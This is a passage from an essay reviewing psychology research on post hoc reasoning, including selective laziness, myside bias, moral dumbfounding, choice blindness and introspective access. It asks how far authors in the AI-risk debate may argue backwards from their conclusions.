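Of the 164 people in the analysis, 141 (86%) kept their first answer after giving reasons for it. Participants changed 13% of valid answers and 17% of invalid ones, a difference small enough to be chance. They were later shown their own arguments as if a stranger had written them. Those who didn't notice rejected 58% of these arguments and were much better than before at telling good ones from bad.

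| | Valid answers | Invalid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the answer while giving reasons (experiment 2, everyone) | 13% | 17% |
| Changed the answer while giving reasons (experiment 2, those who later missed the switch) | 24% | 20% |
| Rejected own argument as a stranger's (experiment 1) | 41% | 66% |
| Rejected own argument as a stranger's (experiment 2) | 43% | 69% |

Even the 17% overstates how well people corrected themselves, because some of them replaced one wrong answer with another. The published percentages imply that about 60 people began with an invalid answer, ten of them changed it, and only about three of those ten reached the valid one. This may be why the paper's discussion section gives the share of invalid answers that people rejected as 5%, while its results section gives 17%. Across all five problems, the average score was 2.9 out of 5 both before and after people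 gave reasons. That also rules out the simplest alternative explanation for their improvement in the last stage, which is that they were seeing the problems again.

People check their own arguments lightly and arguments they disagree with closely, a pattern Trouche and colleagues call selective laziness. Disagreement seems to matter more than authorship, since earlier research found that people are also lenient with a stranger's argument if they like its conclusion.

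Excluding the many people who noticed the switch affects the figures. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had the right answer before the switch noticed it, against 30% of those who had a wrong one, so the people left in the analysis were worse than average at the problem. They were also more likely to change their answers while giving reasons. Of the 86 who missed the switch, 67 kept their first answer (78%), compared with 74 of the other 78 (95%, by subtraction). The retention rate on this one problem is therefore 78% if only those who missed the switch are counted, and 86% if everyone is.

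The switch made people's own argument look like a stranger's, but it also gave them a new answer that they believed was theirs. Some of the 58% may have rejected the argument out of loyalty to that new answer rather than because they read it more strictly. Loyalty alone would not explain why they rejected more of the bad arguments than the good ones. But people who had argued for an invalid answer now believed they had given the valid one, and some may have recognised that it was right. People also made many mistakes, rejecting 43% of their own good arguments and accepting 31% of the bad ones.

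Participants earned 70 cents for a task of about ten minutes, and nobody would hold them to their answers. An author who spends months on an essay about AI risk has more reason to check it, but also more to lose by changing their mind. The experiment cannot show which of these has the greater effect.

### Do intelligence and open-mindedness help?

Intelligent and open-minded people seem no less prone to this. In *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, Stanovich and Toplak (2023) review 25 years of measuring people's willingness to consider other opinions and take contrary evidence seriously, using questionnaires with statements such as "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness". High scorers do better on almost every test of rational thinking, and one version of the questionnaire correlated with all 20 parts of a broad test that Stanovich and Toplak helped to develop. But scores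 do not predict who avoids myside bias, which open-mindedness should prevent. Stanovich and Toplak also describe the bias as independent of intelligence and education.

Among Perkins's 20 high school students, those with higher scores on a short intelligence test produced more arguments for their own side (a correlation of 0.53) but no more for the other side. The pattern was weaker in 99 college and graduate students and absent in another group of high school students. Perkins concluded that able people use their intelligence to support their own case.

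Training in argument can help people find more reasons for their own side without helping them find more for the other. Over a year, students in a high school debate class went from 2.7 arguments for their own side to 3.7, but stayed at 0.5 for the other side. First-year students at a prestigious law school showed no significant gain on either side. But in a four-week course that Perkins and his colleagues designed, students practised finding reasons against their own position, and went from 1.2 opposing arguments to 2.3. So people can learn to find opposing arguments, though the usual training in argument does not seem to teach this.

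Stanovich and Toplak suggest that the bias depends more on the belief than on the person. Someone who is very one-sided about one subject may not be about another, and some beliefs reliably produce more bias than others. They distinguish beliefs that people can check by observation from convictions, which are tied to a worldview and can't be settled by observation. For example, people can check whether health care is the second-largest item in the US federal budget, but whether Americans spend too much on health care is a matter of conviction. If this is right, people are likely to argue more evenly about how a model scored on a particular test than about whether humanity will keep control of AI.

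Recent research mostly supports them. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) had 274 American Democrats and Republicans judge whether 80 political headlines were true, and had 222 people in Britain and the United States judge statements about COVID-19 vaccines. They defined myside bias as accepting congenial claims more readily than uncongenial ones, regardless of truth. None of the 15 traits they measured was reliably related to this bias across both studies, including open-mindedness and cognitive reflection, the ability to resist a tempting wrong answer such as "10 cents" in the bat-and-ball problem. Both of these traits did help people tell true claims from false ones.

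Marin, Lindeman and Svedholm-Häkkinen (2024), in *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, asked 1,325 Finns how well justified they found 50 fallacious arguments about cannabis, euthanasia, genetically modified food, immigration and nuclear power. On a five-point scale, people gave fallacies that supported their own view an average of 2.63 and those that opposed it 1.98. Their attitudes explained about 21% of the variation in ratings, and their thinking style and scientific literacy together explained about 7%. But people who scored higher on a combined measure of analytic thinking and scientific literacy were less one-sided, mainly because they gave lower ratings to bad arguments for their own view.

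The materials may explain some of the disagreement. Marin and colleagues analysed only bad arguments, so anyone good at spotting fallacies would also give low ratings to their own side's. Spotting fallacies is a different skill from recognising a good argument for the other side or thinking of one.

*Reading Conflicting Socio-Scientific Issue Texts* (Ban, Mahmud and Osman, 2026) provides the newest evidence on how people think of arguments. In the study, 57 students at a Chinese college wore eye-tracking glasses while reading a page with the case for and against the safety of genetically modified food. They spent about 36% of their viewing time on the text that agreed with them and 29% on the other. The researchers then asked them for as many arguments as possible on both sides, and the students gave 189 for their own side and 128 against it. Eighteen students gave the same number for each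 side, and none gave more for the opposing side.

That is roughly three to two, compared with nearly five to one for Perkins's students before any prompting. The topics and students differ, and Ban's students had also just read the cases for both sides and knew that the researchers wanted both. The students who knew more about genetically modified food were also less one-sided. This conflicts with the idea that knowledge mainly helps people argue for their own side, although the knowledge test was weak because only five of its ten questions distinguished well between students.

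An author's intelligence or reputation for openness is therefore weak evidence that they looked hard for objections. It is better to check whether the text includes objections and whether a well-informed opponent would recognise them.

### When the first answer is a good one

A one-sided search does less harm when the answer it defends is correct, and first answers often are. On the problem that Trouche and colleagues switched in their second experiment, 63% of people's quick answers were valid. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys have studied this more directly in a series of experiments from 2017 onwards. They asked for a first answer under time pressure, while participants also held a visual pattern in memory, and then let them think again. Many of those who ended with the correct answer had given it the first time, even on the bat-and-ball puzzle.

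These results are evidence against dual-process theory's claim that slow reasoning corrects intuition, and they fit the argumentative theory fairly well. But they also mean that a reader cannot dismiss a conclusion just because its author found the reasons afterwards. The intuition behind it deserves more credit on subjects where people have had practice. Adults have dealt with simple quantities and words like "some" and "none" all their lives, but nobody has had practice predicting what machines more capable than people will do.

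Favouring one's existing beliefs may also often be rational. Stanovich and Toplak note that researchers long treated myside bias as an obvious error, but that it has been hard to show that it is one. If most of what a person believes about a subject is true, it makes sense to use those beliefs to judge new evidence.

Whether it makes sense to doubt evidence against a belief depends on how likely the belief was to be true in the first place. Suppose a chemist holds 1,000 beliefs on grounds so good that 950 of them are true, and checks each with a test that is wrong one time in ten. The test will contradict 95 of the true beliefs and 45 of the false ones. She is therefore right in 95 of the 140 cases where it contradicts her, or about 68%, and does well to suspect the test first. If only 500 of her beliefs were true, the test would contradict 50 true beliefs and 450 false ones, and doubting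 it would mislead her in 90% of those cases.

So the defence depends on how good the grounds for the earlier belief were, and the person who holds the belief is poorly placed to judge that. Kuhn's interviewees were just as sure of their theories when their evidence was bad. The defence also covers only part of what the experiments found. Good grounds for a belief justify a harder look at evidence against it, as with the reader who distrusted the ice cream manufacturers' study, but they don't strengthen a weak argument for it. The chemist may be right to keep her view after a surprising result, but supporting it with the first explanation that comes to mind gives other people no further reason to agree with her.

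## Moral dumbfounding: keeping a judgement when the reasons run out

Researchers can test whether a judgement depends on the reasons people give for it by rebutting each reason and seeing whether they change their minds. Psychologists have done this mainly with moral judgements about taboos. Some participants keep their judgement while admitting that they can't say why, which is called moral dumbfounding. Estimates of how many people do this range from almost none to 68%, largely because researchers disagree about what counts as having a reason.

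### The story of Julie and Mark

In the original study, *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) interviewed about 30 students at the University of Virginia. In one of the stories they used, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, decide to have sex while on holiday from college. She is taking the pill and he uses a condom. They both enjoy it but decide not to do it again, and keeping the secret makes them feel closer. The researchers wrote the story so that nobody is harmed, because harm is the reason people in Western countries usually give for condemning something.

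The interviewer asked whether it was OK for the two to have sex, then played devil's advocate. The interviewer could answer concerns about inbreeding by pointing to the two forms of contraception, and the story already ruled out emotional damage. The interviewer also argued that an act is not wrong merely because it is disgusting. Many students ended up saying something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong." The share who accepted what Julie and Mark did rose only from 20% to 32%, a difference of about four people.

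The students also faced four other tasks, one of which was a story about a woman who cooks and eats a piece of a human body donated for research. Two tasks did not involve morality. One was to drink juice after the experimenter had dipped a sterilized cockroach in it, and the other was to sign a paper selling one's soul for two dollars, which carried a printed note that it was not binding. The last was the Heinz dilemma, about a man who could steal a drug to save his dying wife, which the researchers expected to encourage careful reasoning. Students made fewer bare declarations such as "It's just wrong" about Heinz than about any other task, and fewer admissions that they were stuck.

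The philosopher Stephen Butterfill argues in his 2025–26 lecture *Moral Dumbfounding* that people often forget this comparison, though it is more informative than any single percentage. If students were lost for words only because the interviewer's repeated objections flustered them, they should have been just as lost for words about Heinz.

Haidt took the result as support for his social intuitionist model, but the evidence was thin for such an influential finding. Lund University's psychology department issued the study as a report without peer review. McHugh pointed out in *It's wrong but I can't explain why!* (2018) that the study was the only direct evidence for dumbfounding when he began his own experiments.

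### Did the students believe that nobody was harmed?

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argue that most people who condemn the couple have good reasons, and that the interview discourages them from saying so. They explain what real dumbfounding would require with the example of Cassie, who eats only tuna caught without harming dolphins. A colleague gives her a can with no dolphin-free label and assures her that dolphins don't swim with that species. Cassie would be dumbfounded if she believed him, had no other objection to the gift and still refused it, but not if she privately doubted his research, because that doubt would be a reason to refuse.

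To find out whether people had similar doubts about the story, they asked 24 undergraduates to rate how believable parts of it were, from 0 (not believable at all) to 100. The students gave an average rating of 83 to the claim that Julie and Mark would keep their secret, 25 to the claim that sex would not damage their relationship, and 20 to the claim that it would have no bad consequences for them or those close to them.

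Royzman and colleagues then repeated the interview with 28 other students, of whom 21 condemned the act. Those students could choose reasons from a list and add their own. The interviewer argued that no harm had occurred or would occur, and asked again. Nobody changed their verdict, but the average number of reasons they chose from the list fell from about two to 0.3. Fifteen of the 21 chose a statement saying they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong.

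By the usual signs, these 15 were dumbfounded. Yet when the interviewer asked what they actually believed, all 21 said they could not accept that the act would have no bad consequences. Many had dropped reasons that the interviewer's argument did not refute, such as that the act *could* have hurt someone. Similarly, a person can still condemn drunk driving when one drunk driver gets home safely. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, the students agreed that they should not have withdrawn these reasons. Most of those who could explain why they had done so said they had felt pressured, or had assumed they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible.

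The original researchers were also strict about what they accepted as a reason. They counted students as dumbfounded if they still refused the cockroach juice, because a sterilized cockroach carries no disease. Royzman and colleagues reply that finding the drink revolting is a good enough reason to refuse it. Similarly, they argue that students who said incest is simply wrong may have been stating a rule they held, in which case they did have a reason.

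In their last study, the researchers tried to count the people who had no reason of either kind. First, 53 students judged the story, and about two thirds condemned the act. The researchers then waited four weeks so that the students would be less likely to tailor their later answers to that verdict. They asked the students whether breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong in itself or only when it harms someone. They also asked whether the students could believe that Julie and Mark's act had done no damage.

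Only 14 of the 53 thought both that harmless norm-breaking is acceptable and that this act was harmless. Four of these 14 had condemned it. The researchers interviewed all four and pointed out the conflict between their answers:

- One woman changed her verdict.
- Another woman kept her verdict and gave up the principle that harmless acts are acceptable.
- One man explained that he had only meant to report what society thinks.
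- The other man kept both his verdict and his principle, and could not or would not reconcile them.

That left one dumbfounded person out of 53, or 1.9%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The second woman is a doubtful case. Royzman and colleagues do not count her as dumbfounded, since a person who thinks breaking norms is wrong in itself has a reason to condemn incest. But she adopted that view only after learning that her old one conflicted with her verdict. She may have realised that the questionnaire had never captured what she believed, or she may have changed her principle to protect her verdict. If she changed her principle to protect her verdict, she was reasoning backwards from her conclusion, even though she wasn't dumbfounded.

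Students' doubts about harm raise a similar problem. Royzman and colleagues accept that people who think an act is wrong tend to infer automatically that it does harm, so some students' disapproval may have led them to expect the siblings to suffer. Royzman and colleagues need only show that the students sincerely believed in the harm and could have cited it. But if disapproval produced that belief, citing it would be post hoc justification. In *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019) provide some support for taking the belief more seriously as a reason, because they found that many participants' judgements of such taboo acts were sensitive to how likely harm was.

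### Accepting a reason and being guided by it

McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2020), in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, object that a person may agree with a reason that had nothing to do with their judgement. In their example, John suggests a swim, and Pat says no because changing, drying and washing are too much effort. John then remembers that a surfing competition will make the beach crowded. Pat endorses this reason ("Yeah exactly!"), but he had decided not to go before he heard it.

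They also question the final interviews in the 2015 study. Royzman and colleagues had blamed dumbfounding on social pressure, but they reduced the number of dumbfounded students from four to one by confronting students with their inconsistencies, which is also social pressure. The reduction changed the result, because four out of 53 is significantly more than zero and one is not.

McHugh and colleagues ran an online study with 110 people to separate endorsing a reason from using it. Participants chose between the two statements about norms, read the story, rated the act on a seven-point scale and typed a reason for their rating. They then read a series of counterarguments, followed by a statement that Julie and Mark had harmed nobody, and were asked how the behaviour could be wrong. They could answer that there was nothing wrong with it, that it was wrong and they could give a valid reason,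 or "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason." The researchers counted only participants who chose the last answer as dumbfounded. Participants then rated the act again and answered the questions about whether they could believe it was harmless.

Twenty of the 110 (18%) said they couldn't think of a reason. When McHugh and colleagues applied the 2015 rules, which remove anyone who endorses either the harm reason or the norm reason, only 14 people were left and none was dumbfounded. They then removed only people who had both endorsed one of these reasons and mentioned it when typing their own. This left 52 people, of whom eight (15%) were dumbfounded.

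The counterarguments had almost no effect on what people thought of the act. Eight of the 110 participants changed their rating between wrong, neutral and right, and most of those eight had not first rated the act wrong. Of the 87 who had, 85 (98%) still did at the end. Many of them had reasons they thought were sound, so keeping their judgement was not a failure on their part.

McHugh and colleagues' best evidence against the 2015 rules comes from the 22 people who said there was nothing wrong with the act. Twelve of them had endorsed the harm reason or the norm reason, either of which should have led them to condemn it. So endorsing a principle is a poor guide to whether someone applies it. But the principle may still have influenced the people who did condemn the act. And someone can doubt that a relationship will survive unharmed while thinking that two adults are free to take that risk.

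The 2015 rules probably remove too many people, but the revised 2020 rule probably removes too few, because a person asked for a reason may type the first one that comes to mind and leave out another that matters just as much to them.

In a second study, McHugh and colleagues checked whether 111 participants applied the harm reason elsewhere. They asked how participants would rate two people doing something that could harm either of them, and whether boxing and contact team sports are wrong. Only one participant consistently endorsed, mentioned and applied the harm reason. The researchers conclude that a general harm principle is unlikely to underlie these judgements. But hardly anyone believes that every risky activity is wrong, and someone could object to siblings risking their family ties without objecting to rugby. The researchers accept that people may hold narrower principles about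 particular harms.

In this study, 21 people admitted having no reason for their judgement. Under the 2015 rules, two of 20 people counted as dumbfounded. Nine of 61 did under the revised rule, and ten of 73 did under a version that also required people to apply the harm reason consistently. Fifteen people changed their verdict.

A third study repeated the second with 502 people. On the page asking how the act could be wrong, 377 people still condemned it, and 88 of them said they could not think of a reason. Nine of the 88 had endorsed neither the harm reason nor the norm reason, so they can count as dumbfounded under both sets of rules. The two sides disagree about the other 79, who had endorsed at least one. Royzman and colleagues would say that these people had a reason and did not express it, perhaps because they had just read on that page that nobody was harmed. McHugh and colleagues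 would say that many of them agreed with a reason only once the questionnaire suggested it, as Pat did, and the answers fit either explanation.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The figures in this dispute are percentages of different things, as the table shows.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Björklund and colleagues, 2000 | Everyone who still condemned the act after the rebuttals | 68% |
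| Royzman and colleagues, interviews | Everyone who said they had no strong reason, though all of them doubted that the act was harmless | 54% (15 of 28) |
| McHugh and colleagues, 2020, third study | Everyone who admitted having no reason | 18% (88 of 502) |
| The same study, revised rule | The same admission, without people who both endorsed and mentioned a reason | 18% (52 of 294) |
| The same study, 2015 rules | The same admission, without people who endorsed a reason | 11% (9 of 84) |
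| Royzman and colleagues, surveys | People with neither reason who still condemned the act after a follow-up interview | 2% (1 of 53) |

The 68% includes every student who still did not accept the act at the end, whether or not they had run out of reasons. The 2% is low partly because the researchers divided by all 53 students, although only 14 could qualify under their rules.

How common dumbfounding appears depends on the choice of denominator. Under the 2015 rules, nine of the 84 people left in the third study were dumbfounded, or about 11%. But 59 of those 84 saw nothing wrong with the act, so they had no judgement to defend. Among the 25 who condemned it, the rate was 36%.

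Rates of dumbfounding also depend on whether "It's just wrong" counts as a reason. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) challenged participants about four stories in face-to-face interviews. People admitted having no reason in 17% of cases and made bare declarations of this kind in another 9%. In the computer version, 20% of college students and 16% of online workers admitted having no reason. Including bare declarations in the typed answers raised these figures to 32% and 24%.

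Nearly all these participants were from Western countries. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the computer task in China, in India, and with a mixed group mostly from the Middle East and North Africa. For the story of Julie and Mark, 17% of 42 Chinese students and 18% of 181 Indians admitted having no reason, close to the Western figures. The rates were higher for the story about eating part of a body: 31% of the same Chinese students, 38% of another 123 Chinese students, and 24% of the Indians. About half of the people in the Chinese and Indian groups who judged all four stories were dumbfounded at least once. The participants were students and graduates, so they do not represent their countries, but dumbfounding is evidently not limited to American undergraduates.

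The most surprising result came from a story in which a man pushes someone off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would kill five others. Among the Indian participants, 26% said this was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason, a higher rate than for any other story. The victim's death is an obvious reason, and they can hardly have overlooked it. Presumably some of them meant that they couldn't answer the argument about saving five lives, rather than that they had no reason at all. If so, the computer task partly measures how often people feel out-argued.

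These later studies also don't clearly support the comparison that Butterfill considers so important. Indian participants were dumbfounded less often by the Heinz dilemma (11%) than by Julie and Mark, as the original researchers would expect, but Chinese students were dumbfounded slightly more often by Heinz (19%). Butterfill says the 2017 interviews show a difference between dilemmas more clearly than the online studies do, and he isn't convinced the online versions worked.

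### When people are too busy to find reasons

If people reach the verdict first and look for reasons afterwards, distracting them should disrupt their search for reasons more than it changes the verdict. Researchers test this with cognitive load, a second task that takes up part of a person's attention. Haidt and Björklund reported in 2008 that cognitive load increased dumbfounding but didn't change people's judgements, though they had not published the data.

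Later attempts gave mixed results. In two of four studies from 2018, McHugh and his co-workers found that cognitive load made people less likely to give reasons, but the other two showed no such effect. *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (2023) tested a preregistered prediction with a much larger sample of 1,686 participants, and its results were closer to the original claim. Under load, people gave fewer reasons and were more often dumbfounded, but were no more likely to change their judgement.

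This is probably the best evidence that people can keep a judgement without reasons at hand. It doesn't settle the argument with Royzman and colleagues, because distraction could also stop people from recalling a reason they have held for years. A mathematician who can't reproduce a proof while counting backwards from a hundred may still believe the theorem because of the proof.

McHugh and colleagues suggested in 2023 that people are dumbfounded when they have learned to treat something as wrong without ever discussing why. Families and schools seldom debate incest, so a child learns that it is forbidden and comes to find it disgusting, but hears few arguments. This would explain why taboos work so well in these experiments. It also implies that people could be dumbfounded about non-moral questions if they had habitually judged them without considering the reasons.

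### Running out of reasons in ordinary argument

Outside the laboratory, people rarely face someone who counters every reason they give. McHugh and colleagues open their 2023 paper with the example of a Scottish Parliament committee that received a petition in 2016 to legalise incest between consenting adults. The committee unanimously rejected it in less than a minute, saying there was no public interest in pursuing it, and its chair reportedly called the idea abhorrent. The researchers think a member might have been dumbfounded if somebody had pressed for reasons. Nobody did, so the members could equally have decided quickly because they had reasons and saw no point in going through them.

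Even in experiments designed to exhaust people's reasons, most participants who keep their verdict say they still have a reason. In the first of the 2020 studies, 68 of the 110 participants said the act was wrong and that they could give a valid reason. Some may have relied on that reason all along, while others may have been good at finding a new one. McHugh and colleagues suspect that low rates of dumbfounding partly reflect this skill. The experiments show that a verdict can outlast the reasons a person gives for it, but they can't reliably separate these two groups, so the percentages can't serve as a base rate for conclusion-first argument.

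People are especially unlikely to run out of reasons in the debate on AI risk, because both sides have published far more arguments than any one opponent could answer. An author on either side whose first argument fails can move on to another. A critic who answers only the first argument will not learn whether the author would have changed their mind if no other argument had been available.

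## Whether the reasons people state caused their judgement

A reason someone relied on all along can sound the same as one they thought of only when asked, so researchers have to intervene to tell them apart. Some secretly change a person's judgement and see whether the person can still explain it. Others ask people to think of reasons before judging, and compare their judgements with those of people who go with their first reaction.

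### Explaining a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

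Participants immediately noticed only 46 of 354 switches (13%). Detection rises to at most 26% if we include participants who said later that they had suspected something. This failure to notice, called choice blindness, was about as common when the two faces looked quite different as when they looked alike.

Some participants justified the switched choice with a feature that only the face they had rejected had, so that feature cannot have been why they chose. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say they liked her dark hair. Other participants described the face they had chosen, for example by praising a smile when the woman in the photograph in front of them looked solemn. Independent raters found the explanations for switched and unswitched choices equally emotional, detailed and confident. Johansson and colleagues suggest that on a radical reading, people might be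 inventing most of their ordinary explanations too. But a true explanation and an invented one can sound equally convincing, so the similarity doesn't show that both are invented.

People may care little which of two strangers is more attractive, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tried the method on moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a nine-point scale. About half rated general principles, and the rest rated current controversies in Sweden, such as whether to forbid large-scale government surveillance of email meant to fight crime and terrorism. When participants turned back to the first page, a strip of paper had stuck to the back of the clipboard, revealing statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had strongly agreed with forbidding surveillance now seemed to have strongly agreed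 with permitting it. The experimenter asked each person to read out and explain three answers, two of them reversed.

Participants corrected 47% of the reversals, counting those they claimed to have noticed but did not mention until the experimenter explained the trick. But 69% of participants missed at least one reversal, and 53% argued at least once for the reverse of their own answer in terms that all three raters judged unequivocal.

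Some participants might have noticed the trick and kept quiet. Hall and colleagues doubt it, because participants could easily have said they had misread the form, and the experimenter gave them several chances afterwards to report a suspicion. Those who had argued against themselves also had a motive to claim they had noticed, yet most seemed surprised to learn of the trick.

People with more extreme answers noticed the reversals more often, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of answers at the very end of the scale. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general did no better than others. Someone who has written about AI risk for years would surely notice a form that attributed the opposite view to them, so these detection rates do not apply to them. But the experiment shows that people can fluently defend a position with reasons that did not lead them to it.

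These participants gave up their original conclusion without realising it and found reasons for whichever answer was on the page, so they were not defending a conclusion they had started with. Their reasons were post hoc justifications, but the result also poses a difficulty for Haidt's view that moral judgements come from intuition. Hall and colleagues point out that if people had strong gut feelings about these issues, the reversed statements should have felt wrong to them.

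### Reasons that take hold afterwards

A reason that played no part in a judgement may still affect what the person thinks later. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues tested this in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), which reports two experiments at Lund University in Sweden, with 140 and 232 people. Participants used a tablet to rate their agreement with political proposals from 0 to 100. The experimenter then went over four of the answers with them, two of which the software had moved to the opposite side of the scale. Half the participants only had to read out and confirm their answers, while the others also had to explain them. Everyone rated the same proposals again a few minutes later and about a week later.

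Participants accepted about half of the switched answers as their own. In the first experiment, participants who had accepted a switch gave a new rating on the opposite side of the scale from their original one 73% of the time after a few minutes and 41% of the time after a week. In the second experiment, these figures were 67% and 47%. For unswitched answers, the figures were between 11% and 17%.

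People who accepted a switched answer moved further towards it if they had also given reasons for it. The combined estimates from both experiments imply that those who only confirmed the answer moved about 20 points within minutes and were still about 10 points from their original answer a week later. Those who also explained it moved about 30 points and were still about 20 points away after a week. Explanations lasted from about half a minute to four minutes, and their length made no detectable difference.

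This comparison may be biased, because people asked for reasons corrected about 55% of the switches, while the others corrected about 45%. The gap could be chance, but perhaps having to explain an answer helped some people notice that it was wrong, so that those who still accepted it mainly had weaker opinions. When Strandberg and colleagues compared the two groups on all switched answers, including the corrected ones, asking for reasons made no significant difference in either experiment. So there is strong evidence that accepting a false answer changes later opinions, but weaker evidence that giving reasons adds to the change.

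The change may also last longer for some topics than for others. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) switched people's choices between faces, and Strandberg and colleagues report that the effect on preferences had gone after a week. But Strandberg and colleagues also cite a 1954 experiment by Janis and King that involved no trickery about past answers. In it, people who argued aloud for an estimate about the future were more likely to adopt it than people who did not. An author who writes a case for a view could become more attached to it in the same way.

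### Missing the real cause and naming a false one

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. They varied something that might influence a judgement, measured whether it did, and asked people whether it had. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, present choice blindness as a way to continue this line of research.

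In one study, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked directly whether it had mattered, nearly everyone said no.

People also credited causes that had no effect. Students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Those whose version left out a description of the baby's messy crib found the scene just as moving as those whose version included it. Yet 86% of the students who had read the description said it increased the impact. In another study, 55% of students who watched a film while a power saw ran outside said the noise had lowered their ratings, though it had no detectable effect.

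Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people who are asked what caused their judgement look for a plausible cause. Suppose a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. They suspect that he asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, then checked only that his worst enemies were not at this one. If so, an outsider should be able to explain his judgement roughly as well as he can. They report that outsiders who had only read a description of a study made much the same mistakes about causes as its participants did.

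The theory also implies that people will be right about what caused their judgement when the real cause is plausible. In a study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, participants read about a woman applying for a job as a crisis counsellor, then rated her intelligence and how much they liked her. They were much more accurate about what had influenced their intelligence ratings than their liking ratings. Outsiders were about as accurate as participants for both ratings.

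Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that an influence on a group need not explain every individual's choice. In another of their studies, memorising the words "ocean" and "moon" was meant to make students more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, such word pairs doubled the share of students giving the intended answer, from 10% to 20%. About half of those students would therefore have given it anyway, and one who explained that "My mother uses Tide" may have been right. Choice blindness experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter knows which person received the wrong photograph.

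Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on perception of cognitive processes*, objected that Nisbett and Wilson had used inappropriate statistical tests, defined causality incorrectly and stated their claim in a form that no evidence could refute. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, called Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective and argued that participants' guesses about what the experimenters wanted could explain the results. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stockings study tests whether people know what caused their decision, which is different from being aware of making it. A shopper could correctly report that she compared the weave of each pair and settled on the last, without knowing that its position had swayed her.

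The strongest evidence against the pessimistic view comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. In five studies, people chose between options that differed in several ways, as rental homes do, and then reported how they thought they had chosen. The researchers inferred from the choices how each person had decided, and compared this with the report. Participants were more accurate about how they had chosen than informed outsiders were, which suggests that they drew on something outsiders lacked. Morris and colleagues conclude that people often know how they made such choices.

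These findings are compatible with many of Nisbett and Wilson's. A person choosing a flat may know that she cared more about rent than about light, and still not realise that she preferred one flat partly because she saw it last. People seem to report fairly well on considerations they deliberately weighed, but badly on influences they did not notice or would not expect to matter.

### Thinking of reasons before judging

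If reasons were always afterthoughts, asking people to think of reasons before they judged would not change their judgements. Ng, Luke and Gawronski tested this in three experiments in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (2023). Some participants had to think about reasons that would justify their answers, and expected to explain their reasoning at the end. Others had to follow their gut reactions. The third experiment added a group who had to stop and think about their gut reactions, to check whether any kind of thinking would have the same effect as thinking about reasons.

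Each participant judged whether an action was acceptable in 48 dilemmas (12 scenarios with four versions each). The versions differed in whether the benefits of acting outweighed the costs and whether a moral norm forbade or required the action. This let the researchers separate influences that the trolley problem mixes together. Someone who refuses to push a man off a bridge to save five people may be following a rule against killing, may care little about how many people are saved, or may prefer not to act.

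The researchers' model treats an answer as the result of up to three steps. With probability *C*, the person judges by the consequences. Otherwise, with probability *N*, the person follows the norm. If neither happens, the person chooses inaction with probability *I* and action with probability 1 − *I*. For example, when a norm forbids an action whose costs exceed its benefits, the person will call it acceptable only if they follow neither the consequences nor the norm and then choose action, which has a probability of (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*).

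Thinking about reasons raised *N*, the sensitivity to moral norms, in all three experiments:

| Experiment | Followed gut reactions | Thought about gut reactions | Thought about reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (165 people) | 0.40 | – | 0.49 |
| 2 (249 people) | 0.56 | – | 0.62 |
| 3 (503 people) | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.67 |

Thinking about reasons had no consistent effect on the other two probabilities, and no significant effect on answers to dilemmas structured like the trolley problem. Time spent thinking did not explain the result, since people who thought about reasons took no longer than the others once the researchers excluded unusually slow participants.

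Ng and colleagues conclude that reasons can help to cause moral judgements and are not always afterthoughts. But the effect was small: across the three experiments, people who thought about reasons gave on average about one more answer out of 48 that agreed with the norm. The effect became much smaller, but did not disappear, when the researchers left out five possibly flawed scenarios.

The researchers also did not measure what participants were thinking about, so they can't say which reasons affected the judgements. People may have thought harder about moral principles. Or they may have expected to explain themselves and moved towards answers that others would approve of, since people tend to think better of those who follow moral norms. The second explanation would fit Mercier and Sperber's prediction that reasoning pushes people towards whatever is easiest to defend. In that case, thinking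 about reasons would change the judgement without necessarily improving it.

Ng and colleagues contrast their results with earlier experiments by Stanley and colleagues, in which people first chose how to resolve a dilemma and then evaluated reasons for or against their choice. Participants rarely changed their decision, whichever side the reasons supported. The two sets of experiments used different tasks, but together they suggest that reasons influence a judgement more before someone has made it than afterwards.

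### What authors can report about their own views

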